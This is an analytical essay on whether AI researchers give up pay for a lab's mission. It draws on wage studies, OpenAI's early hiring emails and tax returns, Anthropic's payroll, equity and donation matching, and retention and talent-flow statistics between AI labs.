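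For the second experiment, Burbano worked with a real start-up that was hiring for data entry on Elance, a marketplace where freelancers bid for jobs. Some of the 79 people who submitted bids had read that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. Their average bid was $73, 44 per cent lower than the $131 average among those who had not read this.

That figure is almost certainly more than people will normally give up. A few very large bids in the comparison group raised its average. When Burbano excluded extreme bids and accounted for differences between the bidders, the effect fell from $58 to between $28 and $33. By chance, one group also had more Americans and the other more people from Asia, although adjusting for this made little difference. The message also promised excellent service to customers, so she couldn't tell how much of the effect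 came from the social aims.

Both experiments show that a message can change what people ask for, which a comparison of average wages cannot show. But giving up a couple of cents, or even $30, on a job that ends next week is a much smaller decision than choosing where to work for several years. The workers also had only the company's own claims about its good intentions, and no time to check them.

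### Greener employers in Sweden

The largest study, *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu, 2026), used wage records for the entire Swedish private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017 to test whether people earn less in environmentally sustainable parts of the economy. It had unusually good data on ability, because Sweden's military tested conscripts' cognitive and other skills. Its main results therefore cover only men.

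To decide which employers counted as sustainable, Krueger and colleagues asked 300 people online to rate sectors of the economy from unsustainable to sustainable. Each person rated 30 of the 95 sectors, and the top fifth of sectors became the sustainable group. The researchers then compared men in the same detailed occupation and year who had similar education, skills and family circumstances, such as an engineer in a sustainable sector with an engineer elsewhere.

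Men in the sustainable sectors earned about 8 per cent less. The gap was about 13 per cent in occupations that exist in almost every sector. It was 6 to 7 per cent when the researchers ranked sectors by greenhouse gas emissions instead of by opinion. The main figure was about 10 per cent in an earlier draft, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2021).

Following men who moved between the two kinds of sector lowered the estimated discount to about 5 per cent. Krueger and colleagues got almost the same figure for these men without tracking them over time. The estimate therefore fell because movers differed from other workers, not because tracking them removed the effect of hidden differences in ability, which had masked the whole discount in Stern's data. Among men who spent the whole period in one kind of sector, the discount was closer to 10 per cent.

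This pattern makes sense if preferences vary. People who care a lot about the environment may never leave the greener sectors, and people who don't care may never enter them. Those who move back and forth are more likely to be close to indifferent, so a modest pay difference can change their choice. A study of AI researchers who changed labs would have the same bias, because it would leave out the most devoted employees, who by definition didn't move.

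Krueger and colleagues tested several other explanations for the pay gap. Pay in the sustainable sectors did not grow fast enough to make up for lower starting pay, and a gap remained even among men with more than ten years in the job. People in those sectors did not work shorter hours either. The gap was also larger than the pay difference associated with any other sector feature the survey measured, such as work-life balance or career prospects.

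Sectors may still differ in ways nobody measured. Some polluting industries may make more profit per worker and share it with their staff, in which case their high wages would be weak evidence that people accept less pay to work for greener firms. Comparing workers within the same industry partly addresses this problem. Those at the firms with the best environmental ratings earned about 4 per cent less than others in their industry. A firm's wages were also higher in years when it had bad news about its environmental, social or governance record, as we would expect if workers want extra pay to work for an employer with a damaged reputation.

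The ratings are also a weak point, because the raters had a median age of 24, did not have to live in Sweden, and answered in 2021, four years after the wage data end. Students in two other surveys sorted the sectors similarly, and the emissions figures agree, so the weakness probably affects the size of the estimate more than its direction.

Krueger and colleagues cite other recent surveys and experiments, by Colonnelli and colleagues (2026) and by Schneider, Brun and Weber (2025), as evidence that people will give up pay to work for sustainable, meaningful or socially responsible employers. Together with Burbano's experiments, this research covers Brazil, Switzerland and the United States.

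### From biologists to AI researchers

None of these studies covered AI researchers, who are paid so much more that the same percentage discount may not mean the same thing for them. In the invented case from the start, a researcher would receive $1.15m if she stayed at her lab, and a rival offered her $1.5m. The table below gives the lowest pay at which she would stay if she were willing to give up the same share of pay as the people in each study.

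| Evidence | Estimated discount | Lowest pay that would match $1.5m |
|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues, men who changed sector | 5% | $1.43m |
| Krueger and colleagues, all men | 8% | $1.38m |
| Burbano, Mechanical Turk | 12% | $1.32m |
| Stern, biologists with several offers | 17% | $1.25m |
| Burbano, Elance | 44% | $0.84m |

She gives up 23 per cent by staying for $1.15m, more than Stern's biologists did. If the rival had offered $5m, she would be giving up 77 per cent, far more than any discount in the table. The refusals Amodei described in 2025 could involve sacrifices this large only if AI researchers were very different from everyone in these studies, or expected their shares to make up much of the difference.

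AI researchers might well give up a different proportion of their pay than other scientists do. A biologist who gives up $17,000 a year has to live in a smaller house, while an AI researcher who gives up $1m may not notice any difference in her daily life. This suggests that the proportion should rise with income. But Sauermann and Roach found that people who cared more about money would give up less pay to be able to publish, and very high pay is likely to attract such people to AI. The studies can't show which effect is larger.

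The evidence on ability supports the mission account better. Scientists who rated their own ability highly put a higher price on publishing, and the best-rated workers on Mechanical Turk responded most to the charity message. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2025), summarizing an earlier version of their study, reported that the pay gap in Sweden was larger for men with high cognitive skills. AI labs compete hardest for people like these. But Burbano found no clear difference by ability on Elance, and able people in Sauermann and Roach's survey were expensive to hire whatever else the employer offered.

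Shares make the existing estimates harder to apply to AI labs. Stern could leave shares out because starting salary reasonably summarized a postdoctoral biologist's job offer. At an AI lab, salary may be a third of the package, and two labs can offer identical salaries but shares that turn out to differ in value by millions of dollars. A survey that recorded only salaries would show a large mission discount at any young lab that preferred to pay in shares.

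Williams describes a theory by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), who built on Stern's result to work out when employers gain by letting scientists choose their own work in return for lower wages. Their example is a drug worth $10bn that must pass through ten stages of research. Each stage has a 50 per cent chance of success, and letting scientists follow their own interests halves the chance at whichever stage they are working on. Leaving aside the cost of later stages, this freedom costs the owner about $5m at the first stage and $2.5bn at the last. If it saves $6m in wages, the owner gains by granting it at the first stage but loses far more than it saves at the last.

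A lab that already sells its models to millions of customers is much closer to the last stage. It has little reason to slow its work to save on salaries, and it can easily afford to pay people who don't care about its mission. If it does keep a costly commitment to safety, lower wages are unlikely to be the reason.

The comparisons in these studies are the hardest part to apply to AI labs. Stern compared jobs that allowed publishing with jobs that did not, and Burbano compared a responsible employer with one that had given no sign of being responsible. An AI researcher usually chooses between employers that all claim to be doing good, so their missions can affect her choice only if she values one more than another. The nearest equivalent is an experiment by Frank and Smith (2014), which Burbano describes. Mechanical Turk workers accepted lower pay from a more socially useful non-profit than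 from a less useful one, so people can distinguish between good causes when deciding what pay to accept.

Stern's method could show whether AI researchers do the same, and Williams raised the case of programmers, among other professions, when lecturing on his study. A sample of 66 biologists was enough to find a discount in 2004, and the leading labs almost certainly make offers to at least that many people who also have an offer from another lab. A survey of these researchers would need to collect the terms of each offer and each person's own view of how the labs' missions differed. Responses from people who thought the missions were equally good would not help estimate the discount.

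## What mission-led AI employers have paid

The closest AI equivalent to Stern's list of competing job offers is an email from February 2016. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, was hiring for the two-month-old non-profit and asked Elon Musk, who had promised to fund it, for advice on pay. Brockman listed OpenAI's standard terms alongside what several named researchers could earn elsewhere. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of correspondence made public in OpenAI's blog posts and through Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, another co-founder.

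### What OpenAI's first researchers turned down

OpenAI's founders expected to pay less than their rivals. In November 2015 they were offering recruits $175,000 a year, plus a small stake in each batch of companies backed by Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran. Musk and Altman admitted in their draft of the launch announcement that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". They hoped the best people in the field would care more about the goal than the money.

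On the morning OpenAI announced its launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team. He told Musk that he thought they were all motivated by the mission, but suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year to signal that OpenAI would look after them. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each person's salary by $100,000 and asked for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers. Anyone who promised was accepting less money partly out of conviction and partly in the hope of better treatment later, and it's hard to say how much each motive mattered.

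By February the founding team had salaries of $275,000 and 0.25 per cent of Y Combinator stock. New recruits got $175,000 and a target bonus of $125,000, which they could take in Y Combinator or SpaceX stock instead. Nobody could sell the Y Combinator stock for about eight years, so Brockman discounted its value by 20 per cent a year. Stock that might sell for $750,000 after that wait therefore counted as $125,000. By the same method, the founding team's stock was worth about $260,000.

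The table compares these terms with the alternatives in Brockman's email. It assumes that the founding team received one such stock award a year. The figure for Goodfellow's pay at OpenAI comes from the lab's tax return.

| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere | OpenAI's terms | Share of pay given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 from DeepMind, perhaps $300,000 after haggling | $275,000 plus stock | none |
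| Wojciech Zaremba | about $1.25m from Facebook, in a spoken offer | about $535,000, including stock | 57% |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in shares | $300,000, including bonus | 63% |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 at Google, mostly in shares | $808,000 in 2016 | none in the first year |

Even counting the stock, Zaremba's sacrifice was more than three times the 17 per cent that Stern found among biologists. But the estimate of his sacrifice relies on a spoken offer from Facebook, which might have offered less in writing. Schulman seems not to have given up any pay.

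Tulloch's case shows how asking people to accept less pay for a mission can fail. Brockman wrote that Tulloch was very close to accepting but worried about such a large pay cut. He wondered whether to tell Tulloch to join only if he was excited enough to take it, which would have been an easy way to find out who believed in the mission. Musk replied that OpenAI should offer more and do whatever it took to get the best people. OpenAI's tax returns for 2016 and 2017 do not list Tulloch among its best-paid staff.

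Even small differences in pay could matter to undecided candidates. OpenAI paid interns $9,000 a month, about $2,000 less than Google, and Brockman thought it might have lost a candidate as a result. But Apple was offering researchers $550,000 in cash, and he didn't think anyone good was accepting. Apple's reputation for secrecy may have been one reason. If so, researchers were turning down money to be able to publish, much as Stern's biologists had.

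### The tax returns

As a non-profit, OpenAI had to publish what it paid its highest earners. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects these figures from 2016 onwards, and they are much higher than the standard terms in Brockman's email. In 2016 OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever, its research director, $1.9m. Goodfellow received $808,243 for about nine months' work, and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel received $425,000 for about half a year. *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (Metz, 2018) reports that these amounts include signing bonuses. Together the three received about 44 per cent of what OpenAI spent on its 52 employees that year.

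Goodfellow told Brockman that money was not his main concern, but that he wanted to be able to buy a house in the San Francisco area. Brockman expected Google to try hard to keep him. Siviq, a website that republishes non-profit tax returns, lists his base pay at OpenAI as $208,243, about nine months' pay at $275,000 a year. The other $600,000 equals what he had been receiving each year in Google shares, so OpenAI appears to have replaced a year of those shares with cash. He went back to Google after 11 months. The tax returns don't show why, but he is a poor example of a researcher who took less money for a mission.

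Sutskever is a better example of someone who accepted less pay to work at OpenAI. He told Metz that he had turned down offers for several times what he accepted there, and that others had done the same. If he was comparing those offers with his $1.9m pay for 2016, they were worth at least $3.8m, and he gave up at least half his potential pay. His pay then fell to $748,908 in 2017 and $175,000 in 2018, when Schulman, who was junior to him, earned $541,667. Google had tried hard to keep Sutskever, so he could almost certainly have earned much more elsewhere. But he had already been paid more than $2.6m in two years, and he may have expected a financial stake if OpenAI changed its structure.

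OpenAI also had to raise pay for people who had joined on modest terms. Schulman's pay rose from $275,000 in 2016 to $718,728 in 2017, when Zaremba earned $508,584. Brockman had wanted a "mostly flat salary" with bonuses for strong performers, but by the lab's second year pay among its best-known researchers was hardly flat. The example of the hundred researchers predicts roughly this pattern when a lab needs more staff than believers in its mission can supply, and needs people like Goodfellow.

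Star researchers may also have been worth more to OpenAI than the research they did themselves. Chris Nicholson, who ran the AI start-up Skymind, told Metz that hiring a star also brings in the people that star attracts. A researcher who accepted lower pay because Sutskever was there would have been giving up money for good colleagues, which any lab can offer, whatever its mission.

The pay discount is harder to see for less famous researchers. Metz reported in 2018 that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares at large technology companies. OpenAI's standard offer in 2016 was $300,000 including the target bonus, which was at the bottom of that range.

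Part of the gap was involuntary, because a non-profit has no shares of its own to give, and shares were most of what Google and Facebook paid their best researchers. OpenAI tried to make up for this with cash and stock in other companies. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, which could raise money from investors and give employees a stake. The tax returns are of little use after that. The 2024 return, which leaves out any equity, shows pay of $240,176 for Brockman, less than the lowest base salary Anthropic has advertised for a staff software engineer.

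### Anthropic's payroll

Anthropic could pay in shares from the start, and its stock market filing shows how much it now pays that way. Kabir's figure of $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $1.28m a year, of which roughly $830,000 is share awards and the remaining $450,000 is cash costs.

The annual figure is one quarter's cost multiplied by four, and it may not be typical. Personnel costs for the first nine months of 2026 were $4.8bn, according to 杨, so they averaged about $1.55bn a quarter in the first half of the year. The workforce was growing quickly and was probably much smaller then, which suggests that the cost per head was higher. One-off share charges could explain this. Dividing by the headcount at the end of a quarter also slightly understates the cost per head, because many of those employees had only just joined.

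A bigger problem is that companies generally record a share award at its estimated value on the day they grant it, and do not raise that figure if the share price goes up. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, received shares and options in 2025 that Anthropic's filing values at about $13m. If the company were worth $2tn, those awards would be worth about $330m. The average employee's $830,000 a year in share awards is also an estimate made at the time of the grant, and the shares could turn out to be worth far more.

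The figure probably omits some awards. Under US accounting rules, if shares vest only when a company lists on a stock market, the company normally records no cost for them until it lists. It then records all at once the cost of the work employees have already done towards them. Gerut reports that the Amodeis' restricted stock units start to pay out only after the listing, so their cost should be missing from the third quarter. If ordinary employees hold units with the same condition, the $1.28m is too low, possibly by a lot, and Anthropic's fourth-quarter results should include a very large charge.

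Anthropic also has little financial need to pay below market rates. 杨 reports that its staff costs were more than twice its revenue in 2023 but 15 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, even though its headcount had grown fivefold since the end of 2024.

### Comparing Anthropic with Meta and OpenAI

Company-wide averages are a poor guide to what the labs pay the researchers they compete for. Most of Meta's roughly 67,000 employees do other work. 杨 estimates Meta's revenue at $3.2m per employee, compared with $6.6m at Anthropic and $2.5m at Google. If Meta spent $1.28m on each employee, its wage bill would be about $86bn, or 40 per cent of its revenue. Anthropic can afford to pay nearly everyone extremely well, while Meta has more reason to save its largest packages for a few people. Kabir notes that one of these packages was reportedly worth more than $1bn, and that the researcher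 who received it left after a year.

Lower average pay at Meta would therefore prove little about any one researcher's choice. A recruiter or an accountant could probably earn more at Anthropic, but someone Meta badly wants to hire could earn far more at Meta. Comparing average pay would hide any mission discount such a person accepts by choosing Anthropic.

OpenAI is a closer match to Anthropic, since it also paid researchers in shares of a fast-growing private company. The Next Web reported that Anthropic pays more, but it gave no figures for equivalent jobs, so its report doesn't show how large the difference is, or whether it comes from higher offers or from the rise in the value of Anthropic's shares.

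The critics who mocked Amodei's worry about recruits' motives are right about the ordinary employee, who doesn't appear to be accepting less than the market rate. The Next Web fairly adds that when every lab can pay millions, only mission distinguishes them, and pay can't show who believes in it. A believer and a careerist would both take the best-paid job in the industry, so Anthropic's staff don't have to show what they would give up for the mission. Only a higher offer from another employer would test that. The critics go too far if they conclude that there is no conviction, since the committed researchers in the hypothetical lab with 40 posts also earned the full market rate.

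### Employers with no shares to give

The largest pay discounts today are probably at organisations that, like OpenAI before 2019, cannot offer shares that might multiply in value. METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping control of models that might not be trustworthy, are non-profits, and the AI Security Institute is part of the UK government. All three hire people who could do similar work on a lab's safety team.

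Anthropic's accounts show an average cash cost of $450,000 a year, including bonuses and benefits. A non-profit that matched this would still offer only about 35 per cent of the average Anthropic package. Someone who chose the non-profit would give up $830,000 a year, or 65 per cent, before any rise in the share price. That is in the same range as the pay cut that worried Tulloch.

Few people face exactly this choice. Some staff at these organisations would not get a lab offer, and others would get one well below Anthropic's average. People may also choose such a job for its independence, or because they want to live in London. Some researchers think the leading labs are making the world more dangerous, and would want extra pay to work at one. If they turned down a high offer, its size would overstate how much they value the non-profit's purpose.

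Still, offering no equity filters out researchers who care mainly about getting rich. They will not apply to METR, whatever they say about safety, but they have every reason to apply to Anthropic. The theory also predicts the largest pay discounts at small safety organisations.

### Equal offers and unequal fortunes

Anthropic has a rule against negotiating pay, so two people it hires at the same level in the same month should get nearly the same offer. OpenAI's attempt at uniform pay broke down almost immediately because it had to compete in cash for people like Goodfellow. Anthropic has found uniform pay easier to maintain, partly because its rising share price gave earlier employees enormous raises they didn't have to ask for.

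The rise in Anthropic's share price made equal offers very unequal in practice. Anthropic's outstanding options let employees buy shares at an average price of $2.91, according to EconoTimes, and the company sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026. If two engineers at the same level had each received $1m of shares, one when the price was $2.91 and the other at the listing price, the first engineer's shares would be worth about $28.5m at the listing price and the second's $1m.

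The seven founders have avoided this by staying equal. Each holds between 231 million and 244 million shares, and according to Anthropic's filing, all receive the same pay. Dario and Daniela Amodei each earned $654,167 in salary in 2025, less than OpenAI had paid Schulman eight years earlier. Each now earns $1.4m. The pay consultant Robin Ferracone told Gerut that it is unusual for founders to treat everyone alike, and that pay normally comes to depend more on people's positions.

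Equal pay among the founders is some evidence that they care about fairness, since a chief executive in Amodei's position could surely have demanded more than his colleagues. But each founder's stake was worth about $20bn at the listing price, so it would be odd to call this a sacrifice. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. The pledges are not legally binding, and they concern what the founders do with their wealth, not how much pay they would have accepted to do the job.

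### Giving shares away

Anthropic's treatment of donations may reveal more about its mission than its salaries do. The company matches shares that employees pledge to charity, three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half the workforce takes part.

The match is a large addition to pay for someone who would have given money away in any case. A long-serving employee who pledges $1m of shares sends $4m to charity, while a colleague who wants to keep everything gets nothing from the scheme. Pretending to be altruistic does not help, because employees get the match only by giving. The match is therefore the opposite of a mission discount, since it pays altruistic employees more than the rest, in a form that only they want.

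Donation matching also makes donating from a lab salary a stronger alternative to working for a non-profit directly. With a three-for-one match, a wealthy employee could fund a whole team of safety researchers elsewhere. A committed person might therefore choose the highest-paying job, so accepting a high salary is weak evidence of indifference to the mission.

TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23bn of stock and that the match would add $53bn, at a price of roughly $95 a share. That is an average match of 2.3 to one, which implies that about two-thirds of the pledged shares came from people on the more generous terms. If all the donors were current employees, they pledged nearly $9m each on average, though a few very rich early employees probably account for much of the total. Other shareholders bear the cost of the match, as Weinberg pointed out in *Anthropic's Big Charity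 Bill for Shareholders* when Anthropic showed its figures to investors.

These pledges are better evidence of altruism than what people say in interviews. They are weaker evidence of commitment to the company's mission, since employees can give to global health or animal welfare as easily as to AI safety. Donors may also have pledged when the shares were worth a small fraction of their current value, so they probably thought they were giving up much less than $23bn.

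### What the $44m average means

At the listing price, the shares tied to employees' options and restricted stock units were worth about $232bn, or $44m for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. This figure is not a measure of what the company pays, because it values several years of share awards on one day in November 2026, after one of the fastest rises in value of any company.

The average also hides how unevenly the money is spread. Fore (2026), citing CNBC, reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* that at least 400 early employees had holdings worth $100m or more. If those 400 held an average of $250m, they would have $100bn between them, and the other 4,900 would average about $27m. Even that second figure would combine people who joined in 2023 with people who joined in the summer of 2026. Headcount has grown fivefold since the end of 2024, so at least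 about four-fifths of the staff must have joined since then.

Employees also have to pay about $5.2bn in all to exercise their options at the average price, which lowers the average holding to roughly $43m before tax. Restricted stock units make up $85bn of the total, and EconoTimes notes that employees had not yet worked long enough to receive them. Counting them as wealth already earned would exaggerate what employees have, though the jobs would look even more lucrative if the units were counted as future pay.

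Every $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of the average holding by about $530,000. On the second day of trading, the shares fell from $97.17 to $88.91, which reduced the average holding by about $4.4m, more than three years of the average employee's pay as measured in the accounts. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

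### Did the early employees take a pay cut?

The people who joined between 2021 and 2023 are the most likely to have accepted less pay than they could have earned elsewhere. They are also the least likely to get credit for it now, because they have since made so much money that others may assume they came for it. Judging their motives would require knowing what they expected to earn when they signed.

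This example uses invented figures for an engineer who joined Anthropic in 2022. A large technology company offers her $900,000 a year in cash and shares she can sell at once. Anthropic offers her $300,000 a year in cash, plus shares worth $300,000 a year at the latest price. At that price, she gives up $300,000 a year by choosing Anthropic.

If she thinks the shares have a one in ten chance of rising twentyfold and will otherwise be worthless, each year's shares are worth $600,000 on average, and the two offers are equal. If she puts the chance at one in twenty, the shares are worth only their $300,000 price, and she really is giving up a third of her pay. Whichever odds she believed, an outsider would see the same offer letters, and she would be rich by 2026.

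Most people would not value such a gamble as highly as cash. If she used Brockman's method from 2016 and discounted the $600,000 by 20 per cent for each of the four years before she could sell, it would be worth about $246,000 to her. She would then be giving up more than $350,000 a year, even though she was fairly optimistic about the company.

Caution was reasonable at the time. An early recruit with a firm offer from Google could not have known that a share with an exercise price of a few dollars would sell for $83. Anthropic spent more than twice its revenue on staff in 2023, so it could not have paid them without outside investors. The filing's value for the Amodeis' awards suggests that even in 2025, the official estimate of the shares' worth was far below the price they would soon sell for.

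So some early employees probably accepted lower expected pay than they could have got elsewhere, especially those with the best-paid alternatives. It is not known how many did or how much they gave up. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic was never a non-profit that had to publish its top salaries, and no email like Brockman's has revealed what its first recruits turned down.

Even with a full set of offer letters, it would be hard to separate early employees' belief in the mission from their financial optimism. Somebody who believed in 2022 that AI would soon transform the world had a reason to work on making it safe, and also a reason to expect shares in a leading AI company to do extremely well. The people most committed to the mission may therefore also have valued the shares most. A sceptic who thought AI was mostly hype would have wanted more cash to join, because the mission seemed pointless and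 the shares worthless.

The comparison should be easier for people who join from now on. Their shares have a public price, like Google's or Meta's, and a company already worth $1.5tn is very unlikely to grow another twentyfold. A recruit who takes $1m a year from Anthropic over $1.5m from Meta in 2027 will give up close to $500,000 a year.

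## How retention and talent flows are measured

AI labs rarely publish how many people leave them. The figures newspapers quote come mostly from SignalFire, the venture capital firm that attributed Anthropic's retention to its mission, and Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers. Both firms count people using public career information, so their results depend on what those people put online and how analysts classify it.

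### What a profile can show

SignalFire takes its retention figures from LinkedIn, where people list their own jobs and dates. An analyst matches each entry to a company, classifies it by job title and reads off the dates. For example, an engineer whose profile shows OpenAI from March 2022 to June 2024 and Anthropic since then counts as an OpenAI hire in 2022, an OpenAI departure and an Anthropic hire in 2024, and one move from OpenAI to Anthropic. Because she stayed for 27 months, she also raises OpenAI's two-year retention rate, even though she counts against OpenAI in the figures for departures and moves between labs.

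SignalFire (2025) warns in its report on technology workers that profiles may contain mistakes or incomplete dates. SignalFire's later report, *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), argues that large samples reduce the effect of individual errors. This argument is reasonable for Google, which has many thousands of engineers, but less so for a lab that had only a few hundred staff.

Some people don't update their LinkedIn profiles. *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) mentions two engineers who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta without changing theirs. Contracts can also delay updates. Google DeepMind reportedly bars some researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months after they leave, while paying them their normal salary (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Someone who resigned after 14 months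 and then waited a year before joining a rival could show 26 months at DeepMind on their profile, and would count as retained.

Measuring retention by company also makes large employers hard to compare with smaller labs. SignalFire could not separate Meta's AI staff from the rest of Meta, so its figure for Meta covers the whole company. Large employers can also move restless engineers to other parts of the business. An engineer who is tired of Google's search business can move to Android and still count as retained, but Anthropic has only one big product, so an engineer who is tired of it has to resign and counts as a departure.

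A profile also gives the date a job ended but not the reason. Meta cut about 21,000 jobs in late 2022 and 2023, and those layoffs lower its retention rate as much as the same number of resignations would.

### Two-year retention

SignalFire's best-known result is the share of each employer's hires who were still there at the end of their second year.

| Employer | Still there after two years | Equivalent attrition per year |
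|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 20% |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 22% |

The last column converts SignalFire's figures into an attrition rate, which is departures in a year divided by average headcount. Of every 100 people Anthropic hired, 20 left within two years. That is ten a year from a group that averaged about 90, or 11 per cent.

The measure covers only people hired at least two years before SignalFire did its count. Jackson gives the hiring dates as 2021 to early 2023. Some press accounts got this wrong. Nolan, for example, described the 80 per cent as the retention rate for employees hired over the last two years, most of whom had not yet had two years in which to leave. If a lab hires steadily and keeps 80 per cent of its hires for two years, it will still employ about 90 per cent of those it hired in the past two years.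 OpenAI would score about 82 per cent on the same basis, so the mistaken definition would nearly halve the gap between the two labs.

The Information reported in 2023 that Anthropic had started the year with 85 employees and had since grown to 300. If the group SignalFire tracked had 85 members, an 80 per cent retention rate means that 68 stayed. If two more had left, the rate would have been 77.6 per cent, slightly below Google DeepMind's. The actual group was probably somewhat larger, because it included people who had already left and others who joined in early 2023, but Anthropic's lead over DeepMind still amounts to two or three people.

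Luck alone could produce a much bigger difference than that. If each of 85 people has an 80 per cent chance of staying, the share who stay will fall between about 72 and 88 per cent 19 times out of 20. Semafor similarly reported in *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI was difficult to assess because both companies had small headcounts and short histories.

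OpenAI's 13-point shortfall is harder to attribute to chance. It had 375 employees in February 2023, according to The Information. If SignalFire followed about 300 of its hires, chance would move the gap between the two labs by about ten points either way, not quite enough to close it. But this calculation assumes that each person decides to leave independently, and people often leave together. Nolan reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, had recruited 20 of its staff to her start-up before she announced it in February 2025. If all 20 had been in a group of 375, they would account for about five of the 33 points OpenAI lost.

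Even the headcounts in these calculations are uncertain. Contrary Research says Anthropic had 1,097 employees in 2025, a 471 per cent increase since 2022. That implies 192 employees in 2022, more than double The Information's number, and would make DeepMind's two-point deficit about four people. Fore put Anthropic's workforce at more than 2,500 in August 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), citing the company's stock market filing, puts it at about 5,300 five weeks later. Dividing departures by the lower number would give an attrition rate about twice the true one.

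### How unusual is 80 per cent?

SignalFire's August 2025 report provides a rough benchmark. Just over 52 per cent of engineers at the technology companies it studied stayed for four years, which implies that about 72 per cent stayed for two if people left at a constant rate. By that estimate, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept people somewhat better than average, and OpenAI somewhat worse. The report names Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the leaders in keeping engineers, but it leaves out the new AI labs because they have not existed for long enough. Anthropic's first place is therefore only among a few labs.

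Journalists sometimes track the people who wrote a famous paper instead. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reports that 13 of the 29 people named on the 2021 paper about AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have since left the company. She calls these losses heavy, but they took five years, and a group that shrinks at that pace keeps 79 per cent of its members over two years, which is between SignalFire's figures for DeepMind and Anthropic. Retention was much lower among the 14 people who wrote Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama language model. Jackson found that only three were still at Meta in August 2025, equivalent to a two-year retention rate of about 29 per cent. People who write famous papers get more job offers than most of their colleagues, so neither rate describes a whole lab.

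In June 2026, *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* (Gergely, 2026) gave two-year retention as 80 per cent at Anthropic, 78 at DeepMind and 67 at OpenAI, and described this as consistent with SignalFire's 2025 finding. All three numbers are identical to those from 2025, so they are almost certainly the same data rather than independent confirmation. SignalFire's newer report (2026) covers how the labs are organised but has no new retention figures for them, so the most widely quoted evidence on Anthropic's staff still describes people who joined before the company was widely known.

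### Moves from one lab to another

SignalFire also calculated directional flow ratios, which divide the number of engineers who moved directly from one lab to another by the number who moved in the opposite direction. The ratio was 8 to 1 for moves from OpenAI to Anthropic and nearly 11 to 1 for moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic.

SignalFire published the ratios without the number of moves behind them, and that number may be small. Anthropic had an average of about 190 employees in 2023, so at 11 per cent attrition about 20 people would have left that year. If two of them went to OpenAI, an 8:1 ratio would mean 16 people came from OpenAI. A third departure to OpenAI would have cut the ratio to about 5:1.

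OpenAI was also the bigger lab, so it had more people who could leave. According to The Information, it grew from 375 to 770 employees during 2023, averaging about 570, three times as many as Anthropic. If the ratio compares raw counts of moves, dividing the moves out of each lab by that lab's headcount reduces it from 8 to about 2.7.

That correction is too harsh, because OpenAI was also hiring more people and therefore had more jobs for Anthropic's staff to move into. It added 395 people that year and Anthropic added 215. Suppose engineers had no preference between the two labs, so that moves depended only on how many people worked at one lab and how many posts the other was filling. The expected flows would be in proportion to

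OpenAI to Anthropic: 573 × 215 ≈ 123,000

Anthropic to OpenAI: 193 × 395 ≈ 76,000.

About 1.6 people would then have moved to Anthropic for each one who moved to OpenAI. The ratio of 8 is five times that, so size does not explain most of the imbalance. Five is only a rough estimate, because these headcounts include all staff, not just engineers, and SignalFire's analysis covered 2024 as well as 2023. The words "more likely" might mean that SignalFire had already allowed for size. In that case, no correction is needed and the preference for Anthropic was even stronger.

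Google DeepMind's size alone could explain much of the 11:1 ratio of moves from DeepMind to Anthropic to moves the other way. SignalFire itself said that some of the movement was to be expected, since DeepMind's team was larger and had been there longer. DeepMind had also just absorbed Google Brain. Eleven times Anthropic's average headcount in 2023 is about 2,100 people. If DeepMind had more staff than that, each of them was less likely to move to Anthropic than an Anthropic employee was to move to DeepMind. If Anthropic's headcount is averaged over both 2023 and 2024, when it grew to about 940 people, that threshold is about 4,500.

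Nolan reports more recent figures from Zeki on the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026. Of these, 25 per cent joined Anthropic, 21 per cent joined Meta and 14 per cent joined OpenAI. Anthropic was hiring very quickly, so it would have received a large share of them even if they had chosen at random. Meta took nearly as many, although it describes its purpose very differently.

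Knowing where people go when they leave Anthropic would be more useful for judging the mission, as in the example of the hundred researchers. SignalFire's 8:1 ratio suggests that few engineers left for OpenAI, but it doesn't show where the others went.

Falling recruitment is sometimes mistaken for a retention problem. Nolan also reports that DeepMind made 49 per cent of the hires in Zeki's data for Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. If other labs' expansion had made total hires 2.6 times as large, DeepMind's share would have fallen that far with nobody resigning and DeepMind hiring as many people as before.

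### How growth changes the ratio of hires to departures

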